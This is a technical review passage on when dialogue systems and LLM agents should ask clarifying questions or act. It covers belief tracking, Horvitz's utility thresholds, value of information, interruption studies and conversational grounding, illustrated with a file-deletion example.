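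Researchers who want to measure an agent's belief have to construct a list for it. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models talked to simulated users who began with vague requests for shopping, coding or office work. After each turn, in a separate thread, the model ranked 15 candidate tasks, made up of the one the user wanted and 14 alternatives. For shopping, the alternatives were similar products from Amazon's search results. For coding and office work, a language model altered details of the real task. By the time the models committed to a task, they ranked the right one first in 22% to 32% of cases on average, depending on the kind of work, compared with 48% for people in the same setting and about 7% for guessing. The scores depend on how closely the 14 alternatives resemble the real task, and the researchers could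 choose those alternatives only because they already knew what the user wanted.

Training can also require someone to have recorded the user's true goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rates a question by how much the reply raises the probability the model assigns to that goal.

### Three levels of dependence

A policy for the ticket line can't run in a shell, but the reasoning behind it may still apply there. It therefore helps to ask how much each finding depends on a list made in advance.

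Some findings depend on a list of states and actions short enough for the planner to go through in full. Others depend on a fixed schema, where the possible goals may number in the trillions but a designer has to supply the slots, their values and the forms that actions can take. The rest require only some candidate goals, a way to judge which is more likely given what the person said, and a way to judge how well each action would serve each goal.

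| Finding | Depends on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The exact policy that the planner computed for Flo's reduced model | A short list | The exact planner could not solve the model until the researchers cut it to seven states |
| The POMDP's average of 0.7 points on the ticket line, against −3.1 for the MDP | A short list | The planner used all 1,944 states, and the simulated callers matched its model |
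| Two weak hearings of "Boston" raise its probability to 97% | A fixed schema | The other 99 cities have to share the remaining probability |
| Jason Williams overtakes Jason Wilson | A fixed schema | A directory supplies the names and how likely each one is |
| Summary actions reduce 2,001 choices to three | A fixed schema | Every confirmation has the same form, whatever the city |
| Keeping several possible goals is safer than keeping one | Comparison | A later answer can revive a goal that first looked unlikely |
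| A question should incur a smaller penalty than a harmful mistake | Comparison | The system only has to judge which outcome is worse |
| A question helps only if some answer could change what the system eventually does | Comparison | The system only has to compare its best action after each answer |

The findings in the last three rows came from systems that had a designer's list. The reasoning behind them doesn't require one, but only an experiment without such a list can show whether the findings still help in practice.

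Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested an assistant that uses a language model to propose and weight possible intents, then compares the expected benefit of asking with that of acting at once. The tests used simulated household tasks with more than 230 objects and users who had unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences to draw on, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, the assistant satisfied 50% to 52%, about as many as a system that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

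Parts of a schema remained even here. The benchmark defined success as the share of preferences satisfied, and the assistant used the same formula as its reward. Its best version also divided each intent into parts and updated them separately. This is factoring again, but without slots defined by a designer, and it helped substantially. Factoring suits the task because a preference for non-dairy milk has little to do with a preference for serving drinks first. The users were all simulated, so the result doesn't show how the assistant would cope with real people.

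### Robots that met requests outside the list

Robots still relied on short lists long after telephone systems had moved beyond them. In *ARDIE*, Zou, Chandan and colleagues (2023) built a robot arm that stacks coloured blocks for a person wearing a headset. Its states are the objects the person might want. It can ask the person to look at the object, ask a question about it, or project an image of the planned result. The researchers assumed that each look or answer had a 0.8 probability of being read correctly, and they acknowledge that the system may not scale to more complex settings.

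In *iCORPP*, Zhang and Stone (2020) had a delivery robot rebuild its list of possible requests for each situation. The robot worked out which combinations of item, room and person were possible from general rules, such as one that allowed orders only from professors who had paid and students who had registered. In one test, this cut the possible requests from 40 to 24, and the average cost of the robot's questions fell from 14.3 to 10.5 units with no loss of accuracy. When three items were out of stock, the robot rebuilt its POMDP with 18 states and 29 actions instead of 37 and 50.

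The same rules set the penalties for wrong deliveries, based on how similar two items were and how far the robot would have to walk to correct a mistake. A designer would otherwise have had to write 600 separate values. But the method relies on a closed-world assumption, which treats anything not known to be true as false. It can remove items from the list but cannot recognize a request for something that was never on it.

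*Augmenting Knowledge through Statistical, Goal-oriented Human-Robot Dialog* (Amiri, Bajracharya and colleagues, 2019) describes a delivery robot that addresses that problem by keeping two belief states. The robot uses the first, which covers only the items and people it knows, to choose what to say. The second also includes an "unknown item" and an "unknown recipient", and the robot uses it only to decide whether something is missing from its knowledge base. The researchers separated the two because a single planner that allowed for unknowns would have made conversations needlessly long.

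The robot may add an entry when the probability of an unknown item or recipient passes a threshold, or when the entropy of the first belief keeps rising and falling because the person's answers don't fit anything on the list. In one trial, a participant asked for coffee for Nate, who wasn't on the robot's list. The robot asked whether the delivery was for Ellen, and the participant said no. It then said that it didn't seem to know the person, asked the participant to type the name, and rebuilt its planner with Nate included.

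In 3,000 simulated trials, Amiri and colleagues compared this robot with two versions that each used only one of the signs. They used an F1 score to measure how well the additions matched what was missing. The score is 1 when a system adds everything it should and nothing else.

| Size of knowledge base | Both signs | Probability only | Changes in entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (four items, four recipients and an end state) | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
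| 26 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 37 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The score fell as the knowledge base grew, even though the largest version was still tiny. One reason is that the researchers made the simulated recognizer less accurate as the list grew, and a misheard name looks much like an unknown one.

Twelve students then tried the robot and a version that could not learn. Two of the seven items and two of the seven recipients on their lists were unknown to the robot. On a scale from 0 to 4, the students rated their frustration at 1.50 with the learning robot and 2.17 with the other, and their willingness to use each again at 2.50 and 1.75. With so few people, these differences were significant only at the lenient 10% level. In an online test with 103 people, the learning system needed fewer turns and succeeded more often than one that always added an entry after eight turns, but participants'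 ratings of the two systems did not differ significantly.

The robot could add a new person or item, but not a new kind of request. For example, it had no slot for a condition such as delivering the coffee only after Nate's meeting.

### The shared folder, part by part

An agent's tools restore some of the structure that designers used to supply. Suppose an agent is asked to "delete the old reports" and has a deletion tool with two inputs, which work as slots: the files to delete, and whether to erase them for good. The agent can find the possible values of the first slot by listing the folder, and the second has only two values. If the folder holds 40 files, the user could want any of 2⁴⁰ combinations deleted. That is about 10¹² possible goals, as many as Williams's travel line had. The agent could split the problem into 40 yes-or-no decisions, or keep files in one group until the user says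 something that separates them.

Factoring by file fails in the same way as factoring by name, though. If the user confirms that one superseded report should go, it becomes more likely that the other superseded reports should go too. The decision about each file depends on what the user means by "old", and no schema lists the possible meanings. The word might refer to age or version, but also to reports from before a reorganization or the ones a colleague complained about last week.

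The tool won't reveal the problem either. An empty input shows that something is missing, but the agent can always fill this input with some set of files, and the tool will accept the call even if they are the wrong files to delete. The agent therefore has to track its uncertainty separately from the call. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the agent outputs uncertainty scores with every action.

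To work out what "old" means, the agent can use only the findings that depend on comparing readings. It can weigh the readings it has thought of and look for a question that would distinguish them. It should also reserve some probability for a reading it hasn't thought of, as the delivery robot did for unknown recipients. But learning a new reading takes more than learning a new name like "Nate", which fitted a slot the robot already had. If the user answers "the ones from before we moved offices", the agent has to find out when the move happened and whether to go by the date a report was written or the date it was last changed.

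The deletion tool has no slots for side effects, such as breaking a monthly script that reads one of the files or removing a colleague's only copy. The ticket line's designers could set a single penalty for every wrong ticket, and Zhang and Stone could calculate their penalties from a map and a catalogue of items. For the shared folder, the agent has to estimate the harm file by file. It can search for scripts and documents that mention a report, but the search won't show that a colleague opens the report once a year.

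## When a question is worth its cost

After an agent has estimated how likely the user is to want a file deleted and how much harm a wrong deletion would do, it still has to choose whether to delete the file, ask or leave it alone. Horvitz gave a rule for this kind of choice in 1999, where the action was opening a calendar. The rule uses one probability and a few judgements about how good each outcome would be.

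### Waiting, asking or acting

Let G be a goal that the user may have, such as scheduling a meeting, and let p be the probability that they have it, given the evidence so far. Each option has two utilities, which are numbers for how good the result is for the user: one if they have the goal and one if they don't. The option's expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by probability:

expected utility = p × (utility if the user has the goal) + (1 − p) × (utility if not)

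The program should choose whichever option has the highest expected utility. Suppose the utilities are as follows.

| Option | User has the goal | User doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5p |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.15p |

Acting without asking gives the best result if the user has the goal the agent assumes, and the worst if they don't. Asking takes a little of the user's time either way but avoids the serious mistakes.

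A program that couldn't ask should act when p > 0.9 − 0.5p, which simplifies to p > 0.6. Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.7 + 0.15p > 0.9 − 0.5p, which is when p is above about 0.31. Acting is better than asking when p > 0.7 + 0.15p, which is when p is above about 0.82. The program should therefore ask when p is between about 0.31 and 0.82. Horvitz draws each option as a straight line on a graph and finds the same kind of thresholds where the lines cross.

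If the user is busy, a question disturbs them more, and both utilities for asking fall.

| Loss from interrupting | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.82 | Above 0.82 |
| 0.15 | Below 0.54 | 0.54 to 0.65 | Above 0.65 |
| 0.30 | Below 0.60 | Never | Above 0.60 |

Asking has its biggest advantage at p = 0.6, where it is worth 0.79 and the other two options are each worth 0.60. If an interruption lowers the value of asking by more than 0.19, asking is never the best choice, however unsure the program is.

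The user's situation changes the other utilities too. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is focused on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. A larger screen also lowers it, because an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user was looking at.

### What an answer is worth

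The utilities for asking in this example combine the benefit of the answer with the trouble of giving it. Value of information separates them. It is the expected gain in the outcome from learning an answer before acting, leaving aside the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for language model agents as follows:

V(b) = max over a of Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

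VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here θ is something the user might want, b(θ) is its probability, and U(θ, a) is the utility of action a for a user who wants θ. V(b) is the expected utility of the best action the agent could take now. The second line averages the expected utility of the best action under the updated belief b_y over the possible answers y to the question q. The agent subtracts each question's cost from its value. It asks the question with the largest difference if that difference is above zero, and otherwise acts immediately.

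In the example, at p = 0.6, the best action without an answer is worth 0.60. A truthful answer would let the program act if the user has the goal and do nothing if they don't, which is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. The value of information is the difference, 0.36. Asking was worth only 0.79 in the table, so those utilities imply that the question itself lowers the user's utility by 0.17 on average.

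Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer, whether or not the answer changes what the system does. Suppose p is 0.9 in the example. The value of information is then 0.09, because the program would act without an answer and usually be right. If a wrong action had a utility of −10 instead of 0, the program would do nothing without an answer, and the value of information would be 0.54. The information gain is the same in both cases, because the program starts equally unsure and ends equally certain.

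An informative answer can also be useless if it doesn't change what the agent does. Suppose the reports in the shared folder that are more than a year old are exactly the ones that have newer versions. Asking whether "old" refers to age or version would settle what the user meant, but the agent would delete the same files either way. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this distinction, with tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments. The model should act if one acceptable action suits every preference the user might have, and ask if each preference is feasible but no single action suits them all. If nothing can satisfy the request, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the user's constraints.

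### How LookOut used the rule

LookOut used a text classifier to spot emails that called for scheduling. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns to separate two classes of examples. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It estimated how likely each new message was to be relevant, and LookOut compared this probability with one threshold for asking and another for acting. Users could set the two thresholds themselves or give utilities from which the program calculated them.

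Horvitz also recorded how long several users looked at a message before they opened the scheduling tools by hand. The time increased with message length and then levelled off, and an S-shaped curve fitted the relationship well. LookOut used such a curve to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading. It could also fit the timing to one person's habits, or wait for a fixed period that the user chose.

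The paper sets out 12 design principles. LookOut illustrates most of them.

| Principle | In LookOut |
|---|---|
| Automate something that is truly useful | It finds the date in an email and fills in an appointment |
| Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals | It estimates a probability for each message |
| Consider the user's attention when timing help | It waits while the user reads |
| Weigh costs, benefits and uncertainty | It compares the probability with thresholds |
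| Ask about important uncertainties | It asks when the probability lies between the thresholds |
| Let users start and stop the service directly | The user can start it from an icon and dismiss it by closing the message |
| Limit the harm from poor guesses | It withdraws a question that gets no response |
| Match the precision of help to the uncertainty | It shows a whole week if it can't identify the day |
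| Let users refine the result | The user can edit the appointment before saving it |
| Behave politely | It apologises before it disappears |
| Remember recent interactions | Horvitz gives no example |
| Keep learning | It saves messages as new training examples |

Horvitz measured only the reading times, and the paper plots them for a single user. He does not report how often the classifier was right, or compare people who used LookOut with people who did their scheduling by hand. The paper therefore demonstrates that a working program can run on the rule, but not that users were better off.

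### Where the costs come from

Someone had to choose LookOut's default utilities. A later Microsoft project, the Notification Platform, tried to estimate the cost of an interruption from the user's situation. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, by Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, describes how the system used the user's calendar, device activity, head position and sounds in the room to infer which of about 15 states of attention the user was in, such as working alone with high focus. Users could change the default costs of interruption with sliders. The researchers also planned to draw on psychological experiments about how notifications affect people's work.

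For each message, the platform calculated the net value of an alert in dollars. It counted only the difference between seeing the message now and seeing it later, since the user would read it eventually. Likewise, if the user is going to check the agent's progress in ten minutes anyway, interrupting them with a question now is worthwhile only if the ten-minute delay matters.

Designers can misjudge these costs. Doshi and Roy (2007), in *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management*, built a dialogue manager for a robotic wheelchair and compared their initial values with a user's.

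| Event | Designers' guess | User's value |
|---|---|---|
| The wheelchair completes the task | 100 | 100 |
| It asks an open question, such as "Where did you want to go?" | 1 | −30 |
| It asks the user to confirm the right place | 10 | −1 |
| It asks the user to confirm the wrong place | −10 | −10 |
| It goes to the wrong place | −200 | −500 |
| It wrongly does nothing | −1,000 | −100 |

The designers had treated an open question as slightly pleasant. This user disliked being asked one 30 times as much as a correct confirmation, but would still have answered 16 open questions to avoid one trip to the wrong place.

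Their system started with a range of plausible values for each part of the user model and narrowed it after each conversation. In a test of 36 conversations with one user, it averaged 37.2 points, compared with −16.9 for a version that kept the initial guesses. In another single-user test, which used output from a real speech recognizer, it averaged 55.9 points, compared with 45.0. The wheelchair didn't drive anywhere in these tests. Much of the improvement came from learning the user's vocabulary, such as "the deck" for the parking lot, so the results don't show how much learning the costs helped.

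The user had to score the system after each conversation, which was a poor way to collect preferences. In *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement*, Doshi and Roy report that scoring was tedious and that they often struggled to explain which numbers would produce the behaviour people wanted. They therefore had the wheelchair ask about its own choices. It might say that it thought the user "definitely" wanted to go to the printer, or that the user "may" want to go there, and then ask whether it should go. A cautious user could say yes to the first question and no to the second, which would show how sure the system had to be before it moved.

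To decide when to ask such a question, the system drew about 15 sample models of the user, each with its own penalties and vocabulary, and worked out the best policy for each. It then calculated each action's expected loss relative to the best action under each model. If even the smallest expected loss exceeded the penalty for asking, it asked. It later replaced the sample models with new ones consistent with the user's answers.

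Four people held 57 conversations with the wheelchair's dialogue manager, which had 10 states, 38 observations and 21 actions. It never tried to take anyone to the wrong place. The manager asked about its own choices in 79% of conversations in the first half and 48% in the second. When a user asked for the same place a third time, it asked such a question in only two of eight conversations. Doshi and Roy consider the test too small for strong conclusions, and they didn't run a version without these questions for comparison. Their exact method could handle four possible types of user but not 48, so they used samples instead.

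An agent could ask a similar question about the shared folder: "I'm fairly sure these 30 files are the ones you mean. Should I delete them, or would you like to check the list?" Nobody has to list the agent's actions for it to ask this. But the wheelchair could apply an answer to later trips because the trips were much alike, whereas a user who doesn't want to check a list of old reports may well want to check a list of old contracts.

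### The rule in a language model agent

The rule itself doesn't require a list of actions, so an agent can apply it even to a command that no designer foresaw. Once the agent has drafted a command, G can mean that the user would approve of it, and the agent can compare running the command with asking first or doing nothing.

It is less simple than it was for LookOut. If LookOut offered to schedule a meeting and the user said no, LookOut had nothing more to do. If the user rejects the agent's list of old reports, they still want something deleted, and the agent has to produce another list. The deletions a user would not approve also vary widely in harm, from deleting a spare copy to deleting the only copy of a contract, and the agent has to average over all of them to assign a single value to a wrong action.

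Agents can also reduce uncertainty without asking the user. Horvitz's 2007 essay *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* mentions "additional sensing" as an alternative to dialogue. For an agent, this could mean reading the files. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ask users for information already available in the environment. The rule can include looking there as another option, with its own utilities.

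The probability p is harder to obtain. Horvitz had 1,000 examples of one kind of decision, but an agent that has just written a new command has no such examples and must rely on the model's own estimate. That estimate helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the model estimates p at 0.9 in the first example but is right only 70% of the time in such cases. The agent acts, for an expected utility of 0.70, although asking would have had an expected utility of about 0.81.

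Models can apply a threshold fairly consistently, but this doesn't help if the estimates they compare with it are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes tests in which models decided whether to accept contracts. They quite consistently accepted when their own estimated chance of success was above a certain level.

Errors in the estimate matter most when a mistake is irreversible. The next table varies the utility of a wrong action and keeps the other utilities from the first example. This utility can be negative because the thresholds depend only on differences between utilities.

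| Utility of a wrong action | When to ask | When to ask if interrupting loses 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (easy to undo) | 0.31 to 0.57 | Never |
| 0 | 0.31 to 0.82 | Never |
| −10 | 0.31 to 0.986 | 0.77 to 0.959 |
| −100 | 0.31 to 0.9985 | 0.77 to 0.996 |

When a mistake would be serious, asking can be right even if the user is very busy. But to decide whether to ask, the agent has to tell a 99% chance of being right from a 99.9% chance, and checking that it can do so would take thousands of similar cases. The agent can avoid this problem by making the action easier to undo, for instance by moving files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. This moves the action from the bottom of the table towards the top, where the agent needs to ask less.

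Designers can also exempt some decisions from the rule. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to language model agents, with separate costs for interruptions, questions, privacy, and actions that are wrong or have to be reversed. But it treats authorization as a hard limit. An agent unsure whether it has permission to act may ask, but must not act without permission, however large the expected benefit looks. This protects the user if the agent is overconfident or overestimates the benefit.

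Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models played a guessing game with 100 animals, diagnosed one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, recommended flights and shopped online. They estimated the probabilities themselves, including how the user was likely to answer. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In 18 of 20 conditions, the rule did at least as well as the best alternative, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold. In the combined animal and disease game, the best threshold was 0.9 when each question took 0.01 points off the score and 0.5 when it took off 0.10, so a threshold that suits one situation can fail in another.

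The rule did worse when the cost per question was higher. In the same game with Gemini, it scored 5.01 at a cost of 0.05 per question, while the best alternative scored 3.65. At 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. A rule that asks only when it expects a net gain should do at least as well on average as never asking if the model's estimates are accurate, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues also found that the model's probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

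These experiments used actions and questions that the researchers had defined in advance, with a limited set of answers to each question. They support the rule in conditions much like those of the older systems, but they don't show how well a model working in a shell would estimate a question's value. *Agents' Last Doubt* instead trains a controller to predict each candidate action's chance of success, its interaction cost and its risk of a critical error. Even accurate predictions may not rank the actions correctly when their utilities are close. Trying each action once can also rank them wrongly, because chance affects the results.

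### Interrupting people at work

Dong and colleagues gave every question the same cost. For real users, the cost depends on when the question arrives, and two recent studies of programming assistants give some idea of how much. Both assistants were proactive, meaning they offered help without a request. Most of their messages were suggestions rather than clarification questions, so the studies are better evidence about interruption than about the value of answers.

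Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 programmers each complete three tasks with three versions of an assistant. The first version mainly waited for requests, while the other two were proactive and also started interactions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the programmers rated disruption at 1.56 for the first version, 4.61 for a proactive version with no visible presence, and 3.78 for a proactive version that showed its own cursor and kept conversations next to the relevant code. The difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant. The programmers needed about 19 seconds to take in each response from the proactive versions, compared with 34.5 seconds for the first version, but they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster with the proactive versions.

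The proactive assistants intervened 398 times. The programmers engaged with 53% of these interventions, ignored or didn't notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive. When the assistant intervened after they had run the program, they engaged about two-thirds of the time. Pauses in typing were a poor sign of spare attention, contrary to what the researchers had expected, because programmers who stopped typing were often thinking hard. Some programmers welcomed help after an error, while others feared it would complicate their debugging.

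Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied 15 professional developers who used an assistant in their normal work for five days. The assistant offered suggestions about code quality at three points.

| When the assistant stepped in | Times | Engaged | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed finished changes | 155 | 52% | not reported |
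| After an ambiguous request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Developers were most receptive when they had just finished a piece of work. One said the offers after a rejected edit felt "like advertisement". But the assistant offered different things at each point, such as a review or alternatives to a rejected edit, so the differences may reflect the content as well as the timing. The middle row is the closest to a clarification question, and it covers only 35 cases. Developers also responded faster to suggestions in conversations that the assistant had started, taking 45 seconds on average compared with 101, though they may have used the two kinds of conversation for different problems.

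Both studies support Horvitz's principle that timing should depend on the user's attention. They also suggest that the end of a task is a better time to interrupt than a pause. However, these assistants had access to the developer's activity in the editor. An agent working on a shared folder may have no information about whether its user is in a meeting or waiting for the agent to finish.

### Early and late answers

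Waiting for a good moment to ask can also do harm, because the agent may continue on a wrong assumption in the meantime. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this delay in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by removing information from 84 tasks and giving it back at different points. They first counted how many actions each model needed when the request was complete. They then inserted the missing information, worded as a message from the user, after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. The models couldn't ask for it themselves. In two further conditions, the model had the complete request from the start or never received the missing information.

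The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which has models repair real software. In the table, "goal" means the request left out what the user wanted, and "input" means it left out where to find the data. Each figure is the share of cases in which a model succeeded at least once in three tries.

| Missing information | Complete request | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
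|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal was almost as good as a complete request, but a late one was useless. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet but didn't name a format, and the models used JSON. When they were told early that the user wanted CSV, they produced it from the start. When they were told halfway through, two of the three models had to discard several steps, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format. Missing inputs were less urgent, partly because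 the models could sometimes find the data by exploring.

Gulati and colleagues' results for SWE-Bench Pro don't support the claim in their abstract that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. Even 90% of the way through a task, an answer about the goal raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. A model can often revise code it has already written, which may be why late answers still helped. On TheAgentCompany, the models failed so often that timing made little visible difference. The samples were also small. The figures for goals on MCP-Atlas come from 18 task-model pairs, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.39 is a drop from 14 successes to seven.

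In separate tests on TheAgentCompany where models could choose to ask questions, two did, asking their first question on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task. Asking about a missing goal that late on MCP-Atlas would not have helped much.

How long a question can wait depends on which steps rely on the answer. In the shared folder, the agent can search without the answer but needs it before the first deletion. Horvitz and colleagues used a method called bounded deferral for alerts, in which a device holds a message until a good moment to interrupt but always delivers it by a deadline. An agent could hold a question in the same way, with the first step it can't undo as the deadline. But the user may have left by then, so the agent may do better to search quickly and ask while the user is still at the keyboard.

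## How speakers establish that they have understood each other

Even when an agent asks at the right moment, the user may misunderstand the question or the agent may misunderstand the answer. People face the same risk in conversation and constantly check for misunderstandings. According to *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), a speaker and a listener work on each utterance until both believe that the listener has understood it "well enough for current purposes". This standard is called the grounding criterion, and the process of reaching it is called conversational grounding. What they ground becomes part of their common ground, which Clark (2025) defines in *Common Ground* as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that people believe they share.

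AI researchers also use "grounding" to mean linking words to objects, as when a robot connects "the red cup" with an object in its camera image, and to mean basing an answer on retrieved documents. An agent could do both well and still fail at conversational grounding. For example, it might match "reports" to the right kind of file and quote the team's retention policy accurately, but not find out that the user meant only reports with a newer version.

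### How much understanding is enough

How well speakers need to understand each other depends on their purpose. People who call directory enquiries need every digit of the number, and Clark and Brennan cite a study of British calls in which customers repeated it back word for word more than 70% of the time. Few people would repeat gossip back that exactly. Likewise, an agent needs only a rough idea of what a user means by "old reports" to list some candidates, but a much better one to delete them.

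Clark and Schaefer divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener then accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. They rank five kinds of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column applies each kind to the shared folder.

| Evidence | In conversation | From an agent told to delete the old reports |
|---|---|---|
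| Continued attention | The listener keeps looking at the speaker | It carries on working |
| A relevant next step | The listener answers the question | It searches the folder for reports |
| Acknowledgement | "Uh huh" | "Sure, I'll do that" |
| Demonstration | The listener paraphrases | "I'll delete the 30 reports last edited before 2025" |
| Display | The listener repeats the exact words | "You want me to delete the old reports" |

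The ranking suits telephone numbers, where the danger is a misheard digit, but not typed requests. An agent that repeats "old reports" shows only that it received the words, which nobody doubted. A paraphrase shows how the agent interpreted them, so the user can correct a misunderstanding.

A relevant reply can also expose a misunderstanding that neither person had noticed. In one recorded conversation that Clark and Schaefer analyse, a speaker asks who evaluates a property, is told that the building society's surveyor does, and then explains that the question was about who sets the asking price. Until the surveyor was mentioned, both people had reason to think the question had been understood. Clark and Schaefer conclude that partners can sometimes tell only in retrospect whether they understood each other. This makes their model awkward to program, since a system has to act before it can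 see how the conversation turned out. Traum, a researcher on dialogue systems, considered the main ideas important for designers but the details poorly suited to direct implementation.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argue that partners minimise their joint effort, the work that both do between the start of an utterance and its acceptance. Speakers therefore don't try to make every utterance perfect, because a rough description and a quick correction can take less work than an unmistakable description. In one of their experiments, a speaker described an abstract figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the listener to object.

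On this view, a person who types "old reports" may be relying on the agent to ask what they mean if the phrase isn't clear enough, as a colleague would, so the short request isn't necessarily careless. If the agent never asks, the user has saved effort on the request but has lost the check that made it safe to be brief.

Davies (2006) disputes the idea that speakers minimise their joint effort. After coding how much effort speakers put into their utterances in a set of dialogues, Davies found the strongest support for the principle that each speaker minimises their own effort. If people minimise joint effort, an agent's user will read a long plan carefully when doing so prevents a serious mistake, but if they minimise their own, the user may glance at it and click "approve".

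### Four levels at which understanding can fail

In Clark and Brennan's account, a listener may fail to notice an utterance, to hear it correctly or to understand what the speaker meant. *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (Paek and Horvitz, 1999) adds a fourth possible failure, also taken from Clark's work, in which the listener understands the words but not what the speaker wants the two of them to do. In the paper's example, a visitor tells a receptionist "I have to go to the North Campus," meaning that the receptionist should call a shuttle.

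| Level | What can go wrong | A question that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The receptionist doesn't realise that the visitor is talking to them | "Sorry, were you speaking to me?" |
| Hearing | The receptionist hears "South Campus" | "Did you say the North Campus?" |
| Meaning | The North Campus has two entrances, and the receptionist thinks of the wrong one | "The main entrance, or the one by the labs?" |
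| Intended action | The receptionist takes the remark as small talk | "Would you like me to call you a shuttle?" |

Each level depends on the ones before it. A visitor who gets the right shuttle can infer that the receptionist was listening, heard correctly and understood. The reverse doesn't follow, because a receptionist can hear every word and still do nothing.

A clarification question about the wrong level of understanding can get an answer that the system cannot use. In the CMU Communicator's conversation about Athens, the trouble began when the system misheard the caller, but its next question was about meaning. It asked which of two cities called Athens was the destination, and the question made sense only if the caller had named a city. In the transcript that Williams reprints, the recognizer correctly identified the caller's next word, "neither". The system could not use that answer,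 so it apologised for not catching it and repeated the question, although saying "neither" again more clearly would not have helped.

The caller gave in and chose the Athens in Georgia. The system had asked for a destination, but it treated Athens as the departure city. When the caller said "start over", the system heard the command correctly but still asked them to confirm it. After they did, it asked for the departure city, misheard "Hamilton, Ontario" as "Hilton Ontario", and did not ask the caller to confirm the city.

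### Explicit and implicit confirmation

The system could have checked the city with an explicit confirmation, which asks directly ("Are you leaving from Boston?"), or an implicit confirmation, which mentions the city while asking the next question ("Ok, Boston. And where to?"). According to Williams, explicit confirmations are more reliable because people answer them in more predictable words, but they prolong the conversation and can be tedious.

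A rough calculation shows when the shorter form pays. Suppose an explicit confirmation adds one exchange every time. An implicit one adds nothing if the system is right, and *r* extra exchanges if it is wrong. If *p* is the probability that the system is right, implicit confirmation makes for shorter conversations on average when

(1 − p) × r < 1

The question about which Athens worked much like an implicit confirmation, since it assumed a value that nobody had checked. It wasted four exchanges before the caller could start again. If a mistake typically wastes four exchanges, implicit confirmation saves time only if the system is right more than 75% of the time. If a mistake wastes 20, the system has to be right more than 95% of the time.

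Implicit confirmations differ in more than length, because they also rely on the user to notice an error and interrupt. *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs*, a study of recorded conversations between people and machines, found that users who discovered an error through an implicit confirmation were less likely to get back on track than those who discovered it in other ways, such as when the system rejected what they had said. They also took longer. A likely reason is that after an implicit confirmation the user has to cancel the wrong value as well as supply the right one, often while facing a question about something else, whereas a rejection leaves no wrong value to cancel.

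### A receptionist that worked out what had gone wrong

Paek and Horvitz tried to make a machine diagnose the level at which communication had failed and choose a matching repair. Their Bayesian Receptionist handled requests at Microsoft's campus, such as calling a shuttle or contacting an employee. It estimated the probability of failure at each level using Bayesian networks, which are models of how uncertain variables depend on one another. A camera indicated whether the visitor was looking at the screen. The speech recognizer's confidence and the grammar of the recognized sentence helped the system judge whether it had heard correctly. The system then chose the action with the highest expected utility, and could pick a specific question using value of information, the expected benefit of learning the answer.

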